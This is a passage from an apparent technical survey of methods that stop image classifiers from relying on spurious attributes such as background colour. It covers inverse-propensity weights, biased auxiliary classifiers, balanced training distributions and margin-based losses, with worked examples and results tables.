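The left side is the interventional loss and the right side is the weighted loss. For the colour classifier, the interventional loss is 0.693 and the weighted loss is 4.62. The weighted loss is twice the Jensen average of 2.31 because these weights are not stabilized. For a classifier that uses shape and makes no mistakes, both losses are zero.

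If the bound holds, pushing the weighted loss down also pushes down the highest value that the interventional loss could have. Do and colleagues also point to the condition under which Jensen's inequality becomes an equality, which is that

p_θ(y | u, b) = p_θ(y | u, b′) for all b and b′.

The classifier then makes the same prediction for a shape on every background, as a debiased classifier should. The Jensen gap is zero for such a classifier and positive for one whose predictions change with colour, so the weighted loss penalises reliance on colour more heavily than the interventional loss does.

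The bound is also practical, because training requires only the propensity and one ordinary prediction for each image. There is no need to separate the digit from its background or create new combinations of the two. At test time, the classifier works like any other.

### Training a biased classifier

If the colours are recorded, one can estimate the propensities by counting. Otherwise, Do and colleagues train an auxiliary network, the biased classifier, to predict the label from the bias attribute. They take this idea from Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020). *Learning from Failure* reports that when the bias attribute is easier to learn than the class attribute, networks fit the bias-aligned examples first and the bias-conflicting ones later.

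Nam and colleagues train a biased and a debiased network side by side. In training the debiased network, they weight each example by

CE_biased / (CE_biased + CE_debiased),

where the two terms are the networks' cross-entropies on that example. If the biased network has a loss of 4.6 on a conflicting image and the debiased network has a loss of 0.5, the weight is 0.90. On an aligned image with losses of 0.01 and 0.5, it is 0.02. The formula gives more weight to the conflicting images, but Do and colleagues object that such formulas are heuristic, which makes it hard to understand why they work. Their own weights come from a probability that has a definite meaning.

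Both methods train the biased classifier with generalized cross-entropy. For an example whose recorded label gets probability p, this loss is

(1 − p^τ) / τ, with τ between 0 and 1.

*Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) introduced this loss for datasets in which some labels are wrong. As τ approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At τ = 1 it is 1 − p, which is proportional to the mean absolute error.

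Zhang and Sabuncu wanted a compromise between cross-entropy and the mean absolute error. Cross-entropy puts most emphasis on examples where the prediction disagrees with the label, so a network eventually memorises the wrong labels. The mean absolute error lacks this emphasis but makes training very slow. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, a network trained with the mean absolute error reached at most 38.29% accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data, while one trained with cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven.

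The gradient of generalized cross-entropy, which determines how much an example changes the network, is p^τ times that of ordinary cross-entropy. With τ = 0.7, a value that Zhang and Sabuncu used, an example with p = 0.99 keeps 99% of its ordinary gradient, while one with p = 0.01 keeps only 4%. Generalized cross-entropy therefore increases the influence of examples that the network already gets right relative to those it gets wrong.

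Zhang and Sabuncu want the network to ignore mislabelled examples. In a biased dataset, the examples to ignore are the conflicting ones, because a network that has learned colour first gets those wrong. With ordinary cross-entropy, the network would soon learn them anyway. *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection* (2024) reports that a biased network typically memorises the conflicting examples after a few passes, and uses generalized cross-entropy to prevent this. In *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) criticise existing versions of the loss for underfitting complex datasets. Underfitting is a defect in an ordinary classifier, but a biased classifier is supposed to leave the conflicting examples unfitted.

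### From the biased classifier to the weights

The complete method of Do and colleagues has four steps:

1. Train a biased classifier p_ψ(y | x) with generalized cross-entropy, and stop before it learns the class attribute.
2. Give each training example the weight w_n = min(1/p_ψ(y_n | x_n), γ). The cap γ prevents enormous weights when the probability is close to zero.
3. Multiply all the weights by 10/γ, so that none exceeds 10. The cap can be in the thousands, and weights of that size make training unstable.
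4. Train the final classifier on the cross-entropy multiplied by these weights.

With a cap of 100, an aligned image that the biased classifier labels with full confidence gets a weight of 0.1 after rescaling, and a conflicting image at the cap gets a weight of 10. Since almost all the images are aligned, most training updates are then very small, and the final classifier may take a long time to learn anything useful about shape.

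Do and colleagues deal with this by annealing. Every example starts with the same weight β, which then moves in a straight line to w_n over T steps:

w_n(t) = β + t (w_n − β) / T.

The network therefore learns from all the images at first and concentrates on the conflicting ones later. In their best settings, Do and colleagues used annealing on only one of four datasets, Corrupted CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in which the type of visual corruption correlates with the type of object.

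### What the estimated weights assume

The bound requires 1/p(u | b), but the algorithm uses 1/p_ψ(y | x). Do and colleagues get from the first to the second by replacing p(u | b) with p(y | b), the probability of the label given the background, and then estimating p(y | b) with the biased classifier.

Liu and colleagues had already interpreted such weights as inverse propensities in their 2023 survey. In the notation used here, they start from

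p(y | b) = Σ_u p(u | b) p(y | u).

They reason that if a background makes a label likely, it must also make the corresponding class attribute likely, and that p(y | b) is therefore a good surrogate for the propensity. They propose training a side model to estimate p(y | b) and dividing each example's loss by the probability the model assigns to the recorded label. The resulting weight is the one Do and colleagues use, without the cap.

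However, the survey's weights are meant to recover a different causal target, p(x | do(u)), the distribution of images if someone set the class attribute independently of the background. A classifier trained on those images would not learn the confounded association. Do and colleagues add the bound on the label's interventional loss and a specific method for training the side model.

Replacing p(u | b) with p(y | b) is exact if every class has a single value of u and every label is correct. Do and colleagues justify the replacement by saying that the class attribute is usually distinctive for each class. Even a few labelling errors can change the weights substantially. Suppose annotators give 1% of the invented digits the wrong label at random. Of all the red images, 0.99% are then correctly labelled ones and another 0.99% are zeros labelled as ones. The probability of the label "one" on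 red rises from 0.01 to 0.0198, so the weight falls from 100 to about 51, and half of the images that receive this weight are mislabelled zeros.

The second substitution assumes that the biased classifier ignores shape and gives the right probabilities for each colour. If it has also learned shape, it may give the label of a conflicting image a probability of 0.9, and the weight will be 1.1 instead of 100. Do and colleagues therefore stop its training early.

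Even a biased classifier that sees nothing but colour may give the wrong probabilities, because of the loss that trains it. A further calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how. With ordinary cross-entropy, the best that such a classifier can do is to predict p(y | b) itself. With generalized cross-entropy and τ below 1, the loss is lowest when the predictions are proportional to

p(y | b)^{1/(1 − τ)}.

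The exponent is greater than one, so it widens the gap in probability between likely and rare labels. With τ = 0.7, a conflicting label whose true probability is 0.01 gets a probability of about one in 4.5 million. Without a cap, its weight would be about 4.5 million instead of 100. Early stopping may leave the predictions less extreme, but at the minimum of the loss, γ determines the weight of every conflicting image.

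Do and colleagues expect something similar. They describe an ideal biased classifier as one that gives aligned examples probabilities near 1 and conflicting examples very small ones, so the weights are about 1 and γ. The classifier then mainly sorts the examples into two groups, and the propensity has to come from the choice of γ.

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) weights two such groups without going through a propensity. For a dataset with C classes and a proportion ρ of aligned examples, the paper makes the weights inversely proportional to ρ for aligned examples and to 1 − ρ for conflicting ones. It fixes the remaining constants by requiring equal weights when the data are unbiased, which is when ρ = 1/C. It follows that a conflicting example gets

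(C − 1) ρ / (1 − ρ)

times the weight of an aligned one. Inverse propensities give the same ratio if the classes are equally common and the conflicting examples are spread evenly over the other backgrounds. For the two digits with ρ = 0.99, the ratio is 99 by either method, although the group weights require no assumption about what causes the label.

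## Reweighting as training for a balanced population

Makar, Packer and colleagues use nearly the same weights as Do and colleagues, but explain them without an interventional loss. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2022), they use the weights to estimate the loss a classifier would have on a population in which background and label are independent. The weighted loss equals that loss on average, so their explanation needs no upper bound.

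### A graph of expected shifts

In the graph that Makar and colleagues draw, the label y and the bias attribute b both cause the image. For example, a bird's species and its surroundings both affect how a photograph looks. The label and the bias attribute are correlated, but neither causes the other. Moving a gull to a forest does not change its species. The correlation often comes from an unobserved third variable, such as the place where someone collected the data.

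The label affects the image only through the part that corresponds to the class attribute u, and the background does not influence that part. Do and colleagues draw the arrow between u and y in the opposite direction, because they treat the label as an effect of the class attribute.

Makar and colleagues also assume that some function could recover u exactly from the image, though the function can be unknown. Every label must occur with every background, and the training data must include b, but the trained classifier can be used without it.

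The graph splits the distribution of the data into four factors:

p(y) p(b | y) p(u | y) p(x | u, b).

Makar and colleagues expect only the second factor, p(b | y), to change between training and use. The resulting family of distributions includes the training distribution, one in which the usual pairing of label and background is reversed, and the balanced distribution, where p(b | y) = p(b). This explanation is also causal, but the graph specifies which shifts a classifier should withstand, and no step requires the distribution of the label under an intervention on u.

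### Why the two losses are equal

Each training example gets the weight

w(y, b) = p(y) p(b) / p(y, b).

This equals p(y) / p(y | b), the stabilized weight from the coloured digits with the label in place of the shape. To see what it does, let R(y, b) be a classifier's average loss on images with label y and background b. Since p(x | y, b) is the same throughout the family, so is R(y, b). The weighted loss on the training distribution is then

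Σ_{y,b} p(y, b) · [p(y) p(b) / p(y, b)] · R(y, b) = Σ_{y,b} p(y) p(b) R(y, b),

and the right-hand side is the loss on the balanced distribution.

For the classifier that uses only colour, both sides are 2.31. Without the numerator p(y), the weighted loss equals the number of classes times the loss on a balanced population in which all classes are equally common.

The equality holds for any classifier, but only on average over possible training sets. Makar and colleagues expect weighting alone to remove the reliance on the background with unlimited data, but to have high variance on finite samples.

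### The best classifier on balanced data

A low balanced loss is of limited use if the classifier still fails when the correlation reverses. Makar and colleagues rule this out for the Bayes-optimal classifier for the balanced distribution. They show in Proposition 1 that it uses only u, and that no classifier whose loss is the same on every distribution in the family has a lower loss.

The first part follows from Bayes' rule. On balanced data,

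p(y | x) ∝ p(y) p(u | y) Σ_b p(b) p(x | u, b).

The final sum does not involve y, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The result depends on the image only through u. On the training data, the sum contains p(b | y) instead of p(b), so it does not cancel, and the background remains informative.

For the second part, the loss of a classifier that uses only u depends only on p(y) and p(u | y), which are the same throughout the family, so its loss is constant. Any other classifier with constant loss has the same loss on balanced data as everywhere else, and on balanced data its loss cannot be lower than that of the Bayes-optimal classifier.

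Makar and colleagues tested this on photographs of gulls and warblers pasted onto water or land. When they trained on balanced data, every method they plotted stayed robust as the correlation between bird and background changed in the test sets, as the proposition predicts. When 90% of the training birds were on their usual background, weighting helped, but adding a penalty on the network's features helped more.

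The penalty measures how much the distribution of the features differs between the two backgrounds, and it is only appropriate when used with the weights. Among the coloured digits, 99% of red images are zeros, so any feature that describes shape is also correlated with colour. Without the weights, forcing the features to be independent of colour would therefore remove the information about shape. After weighting, shape and colour are independent, so the network can satisfy the penalty without losing useful information.

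The second test used chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the bias attribute. Makar and colleagues left out many women without pneumonia, so that 90% of the women in the training data had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. In the shifted test data, half of each sex had it.

| Training method | AUC, same correlation as in training | AUC, no correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.62 |
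| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The gains in the first column are surprising because sex was predictive in data with the training correlation. The best classifier for those data would use it, so balancing should not help. The improvement must come from the limited data or from how the network trains. The ordinary network's results also varied a lot, with a standard error of about 0.06 over five runs.

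### Features that mix label and background

Proposition 1 needs a part of the image that the background does not influence. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, do without this assumption and show what can go wrong. They call the bias attribute a nuisance, and define the nuisance-randomized distribution as

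p(y) p(b) p(x | y, b),

where p(b) is the nuisance's frequency in the training data. This is the balanced distribution again. One can approximate it with the weights p(y)/p(y | b), or by training a generative model to produce images for random pairs of label and nuisance.

If every feature of the image depends on the label or on the nuisance, but never on both, the best classifier on balanced data ignores the nuisance. Puli and colleagues give an example in which both features depend on both. The label is a number, and N(m, v) is a normal distribution, with v read here as its variance:

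y ~ N(0, 1), b ~ N(ay, 0.5),

x₁ ~ N(y − b, 1.5), x₂ ~ N(y + b, 0.5).

The number a sets how the label and nuisance are related, and they are independent when a = 0. Adding x₁ and x₂ cancels b and leaves 2y plus noise. But x₂ is less noisy than x₁, so the best prediction on balanced data gives x₂ more weight. A calculation that is not in the paper gives this prediction as about 0.26x₁ + 0.43x₂, which still contains 0.17b.

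Balancing the data removes the correlation between b and y, but the predictor still uses b. On balanced data, the leftover b is harmless noise. When a is negative, b tends to be low when y is high, so the leftover term pulls the prediction the wrong way. By the same calculation, once a falls below about −2.1, the balanced predictor does worse than one that ignores x₁ and x₂.

Puli and colleagues therefore add a condition on the representation r(x), the summary of the image from which the classifier predicts. On balanced data, y and b must be independent given r(x), meaning that once r(x) is known, the nuisance gives no further information about the label. The sum x₁ + x₂ satisfies this condition, but the pair (x₁, x₂) does not, because knowing b would let one subtract its contribution from both features.

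A predictor that meets the condition does at least as well as one that ignores the image, whatever the relation between label and nuisance. Puli and colleagues also prove that if one such representation makes all the others redundant, it performs best across the whole family. That representation also carries the most information about the label on balanced data, so an algorithm can look for it by maximising that information.

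Their algorithm, nuisance-randomized distillation (NuRD), first balances the data and then trains a classifier with a penalty for dependence between b and the pair (y, r(x)). Requiring this independence is stricter than the original condition, and Puli and colleagues show that it sometimes excludes the best representation. However, the nuisance can be as complex as a strip of pixels. For photographs of birds, they used the image border, which shows mostly background, so nobody had to label the backgrounds.

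The table gives test accuracy for the reweighting version of NuRD, which was trained on data with one correlation and tested on data where that correlation was reversed.

| Data | Nuisance | Ordinary training | NuRD | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class version of the Gaussian example | b itself | 39% | 58% | 62% |
| Coloured zeros and ones | Most intense pixel | 10% | 75% | 75% |
| Birds on land or water | Image border | 66% | 83% | 90% |
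| Chest X-rays from two databases | Image border | 37% | 61% | Not available |

For the bird data, the reference accuracy is that of a network trained on balanced photographs. For the Gaussian and digit data, it is that of a predictor that avoids the nuisance. NuRD came close to the reference accuracy in most cases, but it combines reweighting with a penalty, so these results do not isolate the effect of balancing.

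### When the test data are not balanced

Shen and Zhao (2025), in *Boosting Test Performance with Importance Sampling*, start from the test distribution, whatever it may be. Importance sampling estimates an average over one distribution from examples of another, by weighting each example with the ratio of its probabilities under the two. For a classifier p_θ this gives

E_test[log p_θ(y | x)] = E_train[ (p_test(x, y) / p_train(x, y)) · log p_θ(y | x) ].

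The identity requires only that everything in the test data can also occur in the training data. But it contains the test distribution, which is usually unknown, so Shen and Zhao add four assumptions to get a usable weight:

- Images with a given label and bias attribute look the same in training and test data.
- In the test data, all L values of the bias attribute are equally common within each class.
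- The classes have the same frequencies in training and test data.
- The training data combine a minority group that resembles the test data with a majority group in which the bias attribute always matches the label.

The remaining unknown is the probability that an image's bias attribute matches its label. If the attribute is visible, that probability is zero or one. With L possible attribute values and a minority share m, a conflicting image then gets the weight 1/m and an aligned one gets 1/(m + L(1 − m)). For ten colours and a minority share of 2%, the weights are 50 and about 0.10. The classes need not be equally common, so the method suits imbalanced test data.

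These assumptions help explain why debiased classifiers often have lower average accuracy than ordinary ones. Shen and Zhao attribute the loss to weights that target the wrong test distribution. If the test data keep the training correlation, the background helps predict the label, but a classifier trained for balanced data does not use it. In the coloured-digit images of Puli and colleagues, the digit matched the label 75% of the time and the colour matched it 90% of the time. On new data with the training correlation, ordinary training reached 90% accuracy and NuRD reached 75%. When the correlation was reversed, ordinary training fell to 10% and NuRD stayed at 75%.

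Shen and Zhao compared their weights with eight other methods on bird photographs, online comments and two sets of coloured digits. When the bias attribute was known, only their method had higher average accuracy than ordinary training on every dataset. This result is consistent with their explanation but does not test it directly, because the methods differ in many ways besides the test distribution they assume.

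A high average can also hide poor results for small groups. On the comments, their method averaged 87.85% accuracy, compared with 87.59% for ordinary training, but its accuracy on the worst group was 43.33%, compared with 48.17%. Resampling the data lowered the average to 84.59% and raised accuracy on the worst group to 62.17%. Neither result is better in general, because they suit different target populations.

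### Weights from the input and weights from the label

Do and colleagues use the weight 1/p(y | b) to approximate 1/p(u | b). But u and b are both parts of the input, while y is not, so the choice of weight can change which classifier is best. This follows from a standard result and a short calculation that is not in these papers.

Suppose the weight w(x) depends only on the input. For a particular x, the expected weighted loss of a prediction q is

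w(x) Σ_y p(y | x) [−log q(y)].

The weight multiplies the entire sum, so it cannot affect which q makes the sum smallest. The best q is always the true conditional, q(y) = p(y | x), because any other prediction adds a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative. Tian (2024) gives the proof in lecture notes on covariate shift, in which the frequency of inputs changes while p(y | x) stays the same. Tian credits the first analysis to Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*.

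Input-based weights still matter if the model is too simple to represent p(y | x). For example, when a straight line is fitted to a curve, the weights determine where the line fits well. A flexible network with enough data can fit p(y | x) across all inputs, so its best solution is the same with or without the weights.

The weight 1/p(y | b) varies with the label, so it stays inside the sum:

Σ_y [p(y | x) / p(y | b)] [−log q(y)].

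The minimum is now at

q(y) ∝ p(y | x) / p(y | b),

assuming that the image reveals b. Training with these weights produces a different classifier, one that divides out what the background alone says about the label. With the numerator p(y) in the weights, the same factor appears in the solution.

For example, a smudged digit might have a shape that is four times as likely for class 1 as for class 0, and appear on a colour for which only 1% of the training images belong to class 1. If shape and colour are independent within each class, the odds of class 1 are 4 × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.04, and the probability is also about 0.04. Dividing by p(y | b) removes the factor 0.01/0.99, so the odds become 4 to 1 and the probability 0.8. Input-based weights would leave the probability at about 0.04, however many conflicting images they emphasised.

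This difference disappears if the image determines the label. The true p(y | x) is then one for the correct label and zero for the rest, so dividing by p(y | b) and rescaling leaves it unchanged.

When the label remains uncertain, the right weight depends on the causal direction. In the earlier example of zeros and ones, colour is still aligned in 99% of cases, but shape and label now disagree in 1% of images, regardless of colour. In one version, annotators look at the shape and sometimes record the wrong label. In the other, the label comes first and the shape is occasionally misleading, as when a patient with a disease has a scan that looks healthy. The table gives the best classifier's probability that a red image has the label "one".

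| Source of the disagreement | Shape | Weights 1/p(u given b) | Weights 1/p(y given b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators mislabel images | Zero | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Annotators mislabel images | One | 0.99 | Above 0.999 |
| Shapes are misleading | Zero | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Shapes are misleading | One | 0.50 | 0.99 |

A classifier that ignores colour should output 0.01 for a zero and 0.99 for a one. With annotation errors, the weights 1/p(u | b) achieve this, but the weights 1/p(y | b) fail because they multiply the influence of zeros mislabelled as ones. With misleading shapes, 1/p(y | b) works and 1/p(u | b) does not.

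The first version matches the causal direction that Do and colleagues assume, and the second matches the graph of Makar and colleagues, so each kind of weight is correct under one of the two accounts. Do and colleagues train with an estimate of 1/p(y | b), so when labels are uncertain, their algorithm fits Makar and colleagues' graph better than their own account.

### Putting the correction into the output

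Bias balancing reaches the same solution as the label-based weights without weighting any examples. Hong and Yang (2021), in *Unbiased Classification Through Bias-Contrastive and Bias-Balanced Learning*, define a target population in which all C classes are equally common on every background:

p_target(x, y, b) = p(x | y, b) · (1/C) · p(b).

Let η_y be the score that the network gives to class y. The aim is for the softmax of these scores to equal p_target(y | x). During training, Hong and Yang add the logarithm of p(y | b) to each score before applying the softmax, so the loss for an example with label y and background b is

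−log [ exp(η_y + log p(y | b)) / Σ_k exp(η_k + log p(k | b)) ],

where k runs over the classes. When the network classifies new images, it uses the scores η alone and needs no record of the background.

The proof by Hong and Yang uses the same causal graph as Makar and colleagues, with arrows from the label and the background to the image. By Bayes' rule, p(y | x, b) is proportional to p(x | y, b) p(y | b). The first factor is the same in the training data and the target population, and the second is uniform in the target population. So multiplying the target prediction by the training data's p(y | b) and rescaling gives the correct prediction for the training data. The proof also replaces p(y | x, b) with p(y | x), which is valid only if the background can be determined from the image.

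For the smudged digit, the network learns to output a probability of 0.04 after the addition. The added terms already contribute odds of 0.01 to 0.99, so the scores must contribute odds of 4 to 1. At test time, the scores alone give a probability of 0.8, the same as with the weights 1/p(y | b).

The two methods train differently. If a network starts with equal scores for both digits, its initial prediction under bias balancing is p(y | b), which gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on aligned images and 0.01 on conflicting ones. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the correct label's score has size one minus that probability, which is 0.01 for an aligned image and 0.99 for a conflicting one. Each conflicting image therefore starts with 99 times the influence of an aligned one, as it would with weights, but no image can have a gradient larger than one. Learning the link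 between colour and label also would not reduce the network's loss, because the added term already contains that link.

Makar and colleagues focus on cases where a classifier that ignores the background could do as well as any other on the training distribution, but training produces one that relies on the background. A difference between the training and test populations explains why that classifier fails on the test population, but not why training produced it.

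## Training dynamics as the cause of reliance on spurious attributes

In many benchmarks, the training data already favour the right classifier. Puli and Zhang, who had earlier developed NuRD, studied this case with other colleagues in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023). They trace the reliance on backgrounds to the way gradient descent minimises cross-entropy.

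Their argument starts from a class attribute that determines the label, as a bird's body settles its species. The bias attribute then gives no further information, so

p(y | u, b) = p(y | u).

This holds in the training data, in the test data and in any balanced population, so the same classifier, which ignores b, is Bayes-optimal in all of them. Balancing the data can therefore only change which classifier training produces.

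Puli and colleagues call such problems perception tasks. One example is judging from a photograph whether a celebrity is blond, where the hair determines the answer but gender correlates with it. The assumption that the input determines the label is less safe for online comments, since people disagree about whether some of them are toxic.

### A linear experiment

The simplest version of the problem has a label y of +1 or −1, equally often, and a class attribute u equal to y. The bias attribute b is also +1 or −1, and matches y with probability 0.9 in training but only 0.1 in the test data. The classifier sees

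x = (s·b, u, δ),

where s is 10 and δ consists of 298 coordinates of random noise. It has one coefficient for each of the 300 inputs and predicts the sign of

f(x) = w_b·s·b + w_u·u + w_δ·δ.

A classifier with w_u = 1 and all other coefficients at zero would never make a mistake. Puli and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,000 examples, and it got 100% accuracy on the training data but less than 40% on the test data, even after 50,000 epochs (passes through the data). The training loss was about 10⁻⁹, so training had not got stuck.

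Test accuracy was about 90% on bias-aligned examples and 30% on bias-conflicting ones. The classifier had used b for the aligned examples and memorised the noise in the 100 or so conflicting training examples, which doesn't help it classify new ones. A network with one hidden layer of 200 units, trained on 3,000 examples with 100 inputs, also stayed below 50%.

The factor s makes b easy to learn. A small change in w_b moves the prediction ten times as far as the same change in w_u, so gradient descent comes to rely on b first. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result for a two-layer network. In its setup, the label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, so neither input alone predicts it, while a simpler spurious feature correlates with the label. The spurious feature competes with the true rule and eventually suppresses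 it, and it always dominates when the correlation is maximal.

### The maximum-margin classifier

Puli and colleagues explain the failure by the classifier that gradient descent approaches in the long run. The margin of an example is y·f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right and grows with confidence. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest coefficients that give every training example a margin of at least 1:

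minimise w_b² + w_u² + ‖w_δ‖², subject to y_n f(x_n) ≥ 1 for all n.

Using u alone requires w_u = 1, at a cost of 1. Using b requires only w_b = 1/s, at a cost of 1/s², or 0.01, but this gives the k conflicting examples a margin of −1. Noise can make up the difference. Suppose w_δ is the sum of the conflicting examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label and by a small number γ. With d noise coordinates, this adds about γd to the margin of every conflicting example, because each noise vector has a squared length of about d. It changes the aligned examples' margins only by random amounts of order γ√(kd). Setting γ to 2/d raises the conflicting margins from −1 to 1, and the total cost is roughly

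1/s² + 4k/d.

With 10 conflicting examples and 10,000 noise coordinates, that is 0.014, before a small allowance for the random amounts. Memorising the conflicting examples is then far easier than using the attribute that explains every example.

Theorem 1 makes this precise. There are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that, if

n > N₀, k < n/10, d ≥ C₁ k log(3n) and s > C₂ √(d/k),

then with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) the maximum-margin classifier has

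s·w_b > w_u.

Here n is the number of training examples and d is now the total number of inputs. On new conflicting examples, the two attributes together contribute w_u − s·w_b, which is negative, so accuracy is at best 50%. The result can hold when the model has fewer coefficients than examples, whereas earlier explanations often blamed too many coefficients. In that case, however, the third condition requires the share of conflicting examples to shrink as n grows.

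The theorem does not cover the experiment it is meant to explain. With the constants in the published proof, the theorem would require more than a million inputs for 100 conflicting examples, and the experiment had 300. A calculation that is not in the paper, using a large-sample approximation for Gaussian noise, suggests that the maximum-margin classifier would succeed in the experiment. Any classifier that meets the margin constraints while relying more on b than on u would have an objective value of at least about 1.6, compared with 1 for using u alone, where lower is better. If this is right, the trained classifier was still far from the maximum margin after 50,000 epochs, and it failed because of the path training took.

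### Losses that favour equal margins

A classifier that uses only u gives every example the same margin, while one that relies on b gives aligned examples larger margins than conflicting ones. Theorem 2 shows that, with fewer inputs than examples, any linear classifier with equal positive margins on all the training data must use u alone. The noise varies between examples, and the classifier has too few coefficients to cancel that variation in all of them.

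Ordinary cross-entropy always falls as a margin m grows. For two classes it is log(1 + e^(−m)). Puli and colleagues propose four losses that fall up to some margin and then rise, which they call margin control. One adds a penalty on the squared score,

log(1 + e^(−m)) + λ f(x)²,

which earlier researchers had introduced as spectral decoupling. Another, σ-stitch, follows cross-entropy up to a threshold and then reverses direction. A third adds a gentler penalty, λ log(1 + f(x)²), and the fourth shrinks large margins before computing the loss. With these losses, the linear classifier came to rely on u, reaching perfect or nearly perfect test accuracy.

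Puli and colleagues then tested the losses on larger datasets. CelebA is the hair-colour task, Waterbirds has birds on land or water backgrounds, and CivilComments has online comments that may mention demographic groups. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, where a group is a combination of label and bias attribute. In each cell, the first number is the accuracy when the settings and stopping time were chosen using group labels in the validation data, and the second is the accuracy when they were chosen without those labels.

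| Training method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.8% / 57.5% | 70.8% / 69.1% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% / 53.3% | 71.7% / 71.7% | 69.9% / 53.4% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1% / 67.8% | 68.0% / 60.0% | 68.8% / 61.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4% / 70.3% | 80.5% / 78.7% | 69.9% / 67.8% |
| σ-stitch | 81.1% / 76.7% | 75.9% / 74.5% | 67.8% / 66.0% |

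Like the method of Do and colleagues, Just Train Twice trains a first network and uses it to give more weight to examples that appear to be conflicting. Correct-n-Contrast also uses a first network, but then pushes examples with the same label towards similar features. Without group labels for validation, Just Train Twice did worse than ordinary training on two of the three datasets, while all four margin-control losses beat it on all three.

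These networks have far more coefficients than examples, so equal margins no longer guarantee that a classifier ignores b, and Theorem 2 does not explain the gains. Each figure averages only two runs. Results from ordinary training varied by more than 20 points on CelebA, depending on the learning rate (the size of each training step) and weight decay (a penalty on large coefficients). Puli and colleagues suggest that high values of both keep margins from growing, as their losses do. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also links large learning rates to robustness.

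### Why the effect of weights fades

Data are separable if the model can classify every training example correctly. On separable data, cross-entropy has no finite minimum, because multiplying all the coefficients of a perfect linear classifier by two lowers the loss further. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the coefficients of a linear classifier after t steps are

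w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the maximum-margin solution and ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t, if at all. The classifier therefore turns towards the maximum-margin direction. At large margins the loss is close to e^(−m), so the examples with the smallest margins dominate the gradient.

Fixed weights do not change this limit. If an example has weight a, its loss at a large margin is about

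a·e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log a)).

Giving an example a weight of 100 has the same effect as subtracting 4.6 from its margin. This matters when margins are around 5, but margins grow without limit while the 4.6 stays the same. If the maximum-margin classifier relies on the shortcut, as in Theorem 1, weighting by inverse propensities cannot prevent this reliance in the long run. Puli and colleagues note that discarding aligned examples can prevent it, because doing so removes some of the constraints that define the maximum margin, though a smaller dataset is easier to memorise.

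Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the effect of importance weights also fades as deep networks train. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, with relative class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the weights had no clear relationship to that number. Discarding images from one class had a lasting effect, and weights did not correct the resulting imbalance.

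The effect of the weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the images the wrong label. In a large population with such errors, label-based weights change the best classifier, as in the smudged digit example. But a network that memorises every training label, including the wrong ones, makes its training data separable, so the population result does not apply to the classifier it learns.

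Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, worked out what weights can still do in linear models. On separable data, they change how fast training approaches the maximum margin. The bound on the remaining distance has the form

(log n + D + M) / (γ log t),

where γ is the maximum margin, M limits the size of the weights, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weights and each example's importance in the maximum-margin solution. Extra weight on examples near the boundary can therefore speed up training. Where the data are not separable, the weights help determine the final solution.

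Regularization can also preserve an effect of the weights. An L2 penalty grows with the squared coefficients, which stops them from increasing indefinitely. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the weights' influence, whereas dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. The size of the effect then depends on the penalty as well as on the weights, so a propensity alone no longer determines the correction. The penalty is also not enough by itself. In a version of the linear experiment with 800 inputs, Puli and colleagues got only about 50% test accuracy with a small L2 penalty, and larger penalties reduced it further.

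A third option is to alter the margins. The bias-balancing loss of Hong and Yang adds log p(y | b) to each score. This is again a fixed shift, so by the same reasoning its effect should also fade in separable problems. A lasting correction has to grow with the scores, for instance by multiplying each group's scores by a different factor. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) cites several studies in which such losses help but ordinary weights do not.

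### Weights in finite training

Training approaches the maximum margin extremely slowly. Soudry and colleagues showed that the distance from it typically shrinks like 1/log t, while the loss falls like 1/t. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments with the language model BERT, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, although people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Weights can therefore make a practical difference even if they have no effect in the limit.

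Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, show how this happens with classes of unequal size. They trained a network on four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Ordinary training separated the two common digits by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. When the loss was re-weighted, the network learned all these distinctions at a similar pace, with balanced progress by step 70.

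Their mathematical model shows the same pattern. If common classes are R times as large as rare ones, ordinary training takes √R times as long to learn the last distinction as the first, or 3.2 times as long for R = 10. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class size reduce this ratio to 1.13 for R = 10 and keep it at or below √2 for any R. Training reaches the same final solution with or without these weights. The model uses squared loss and describes only the training data, so applying it to spurious attributes is an analogy.

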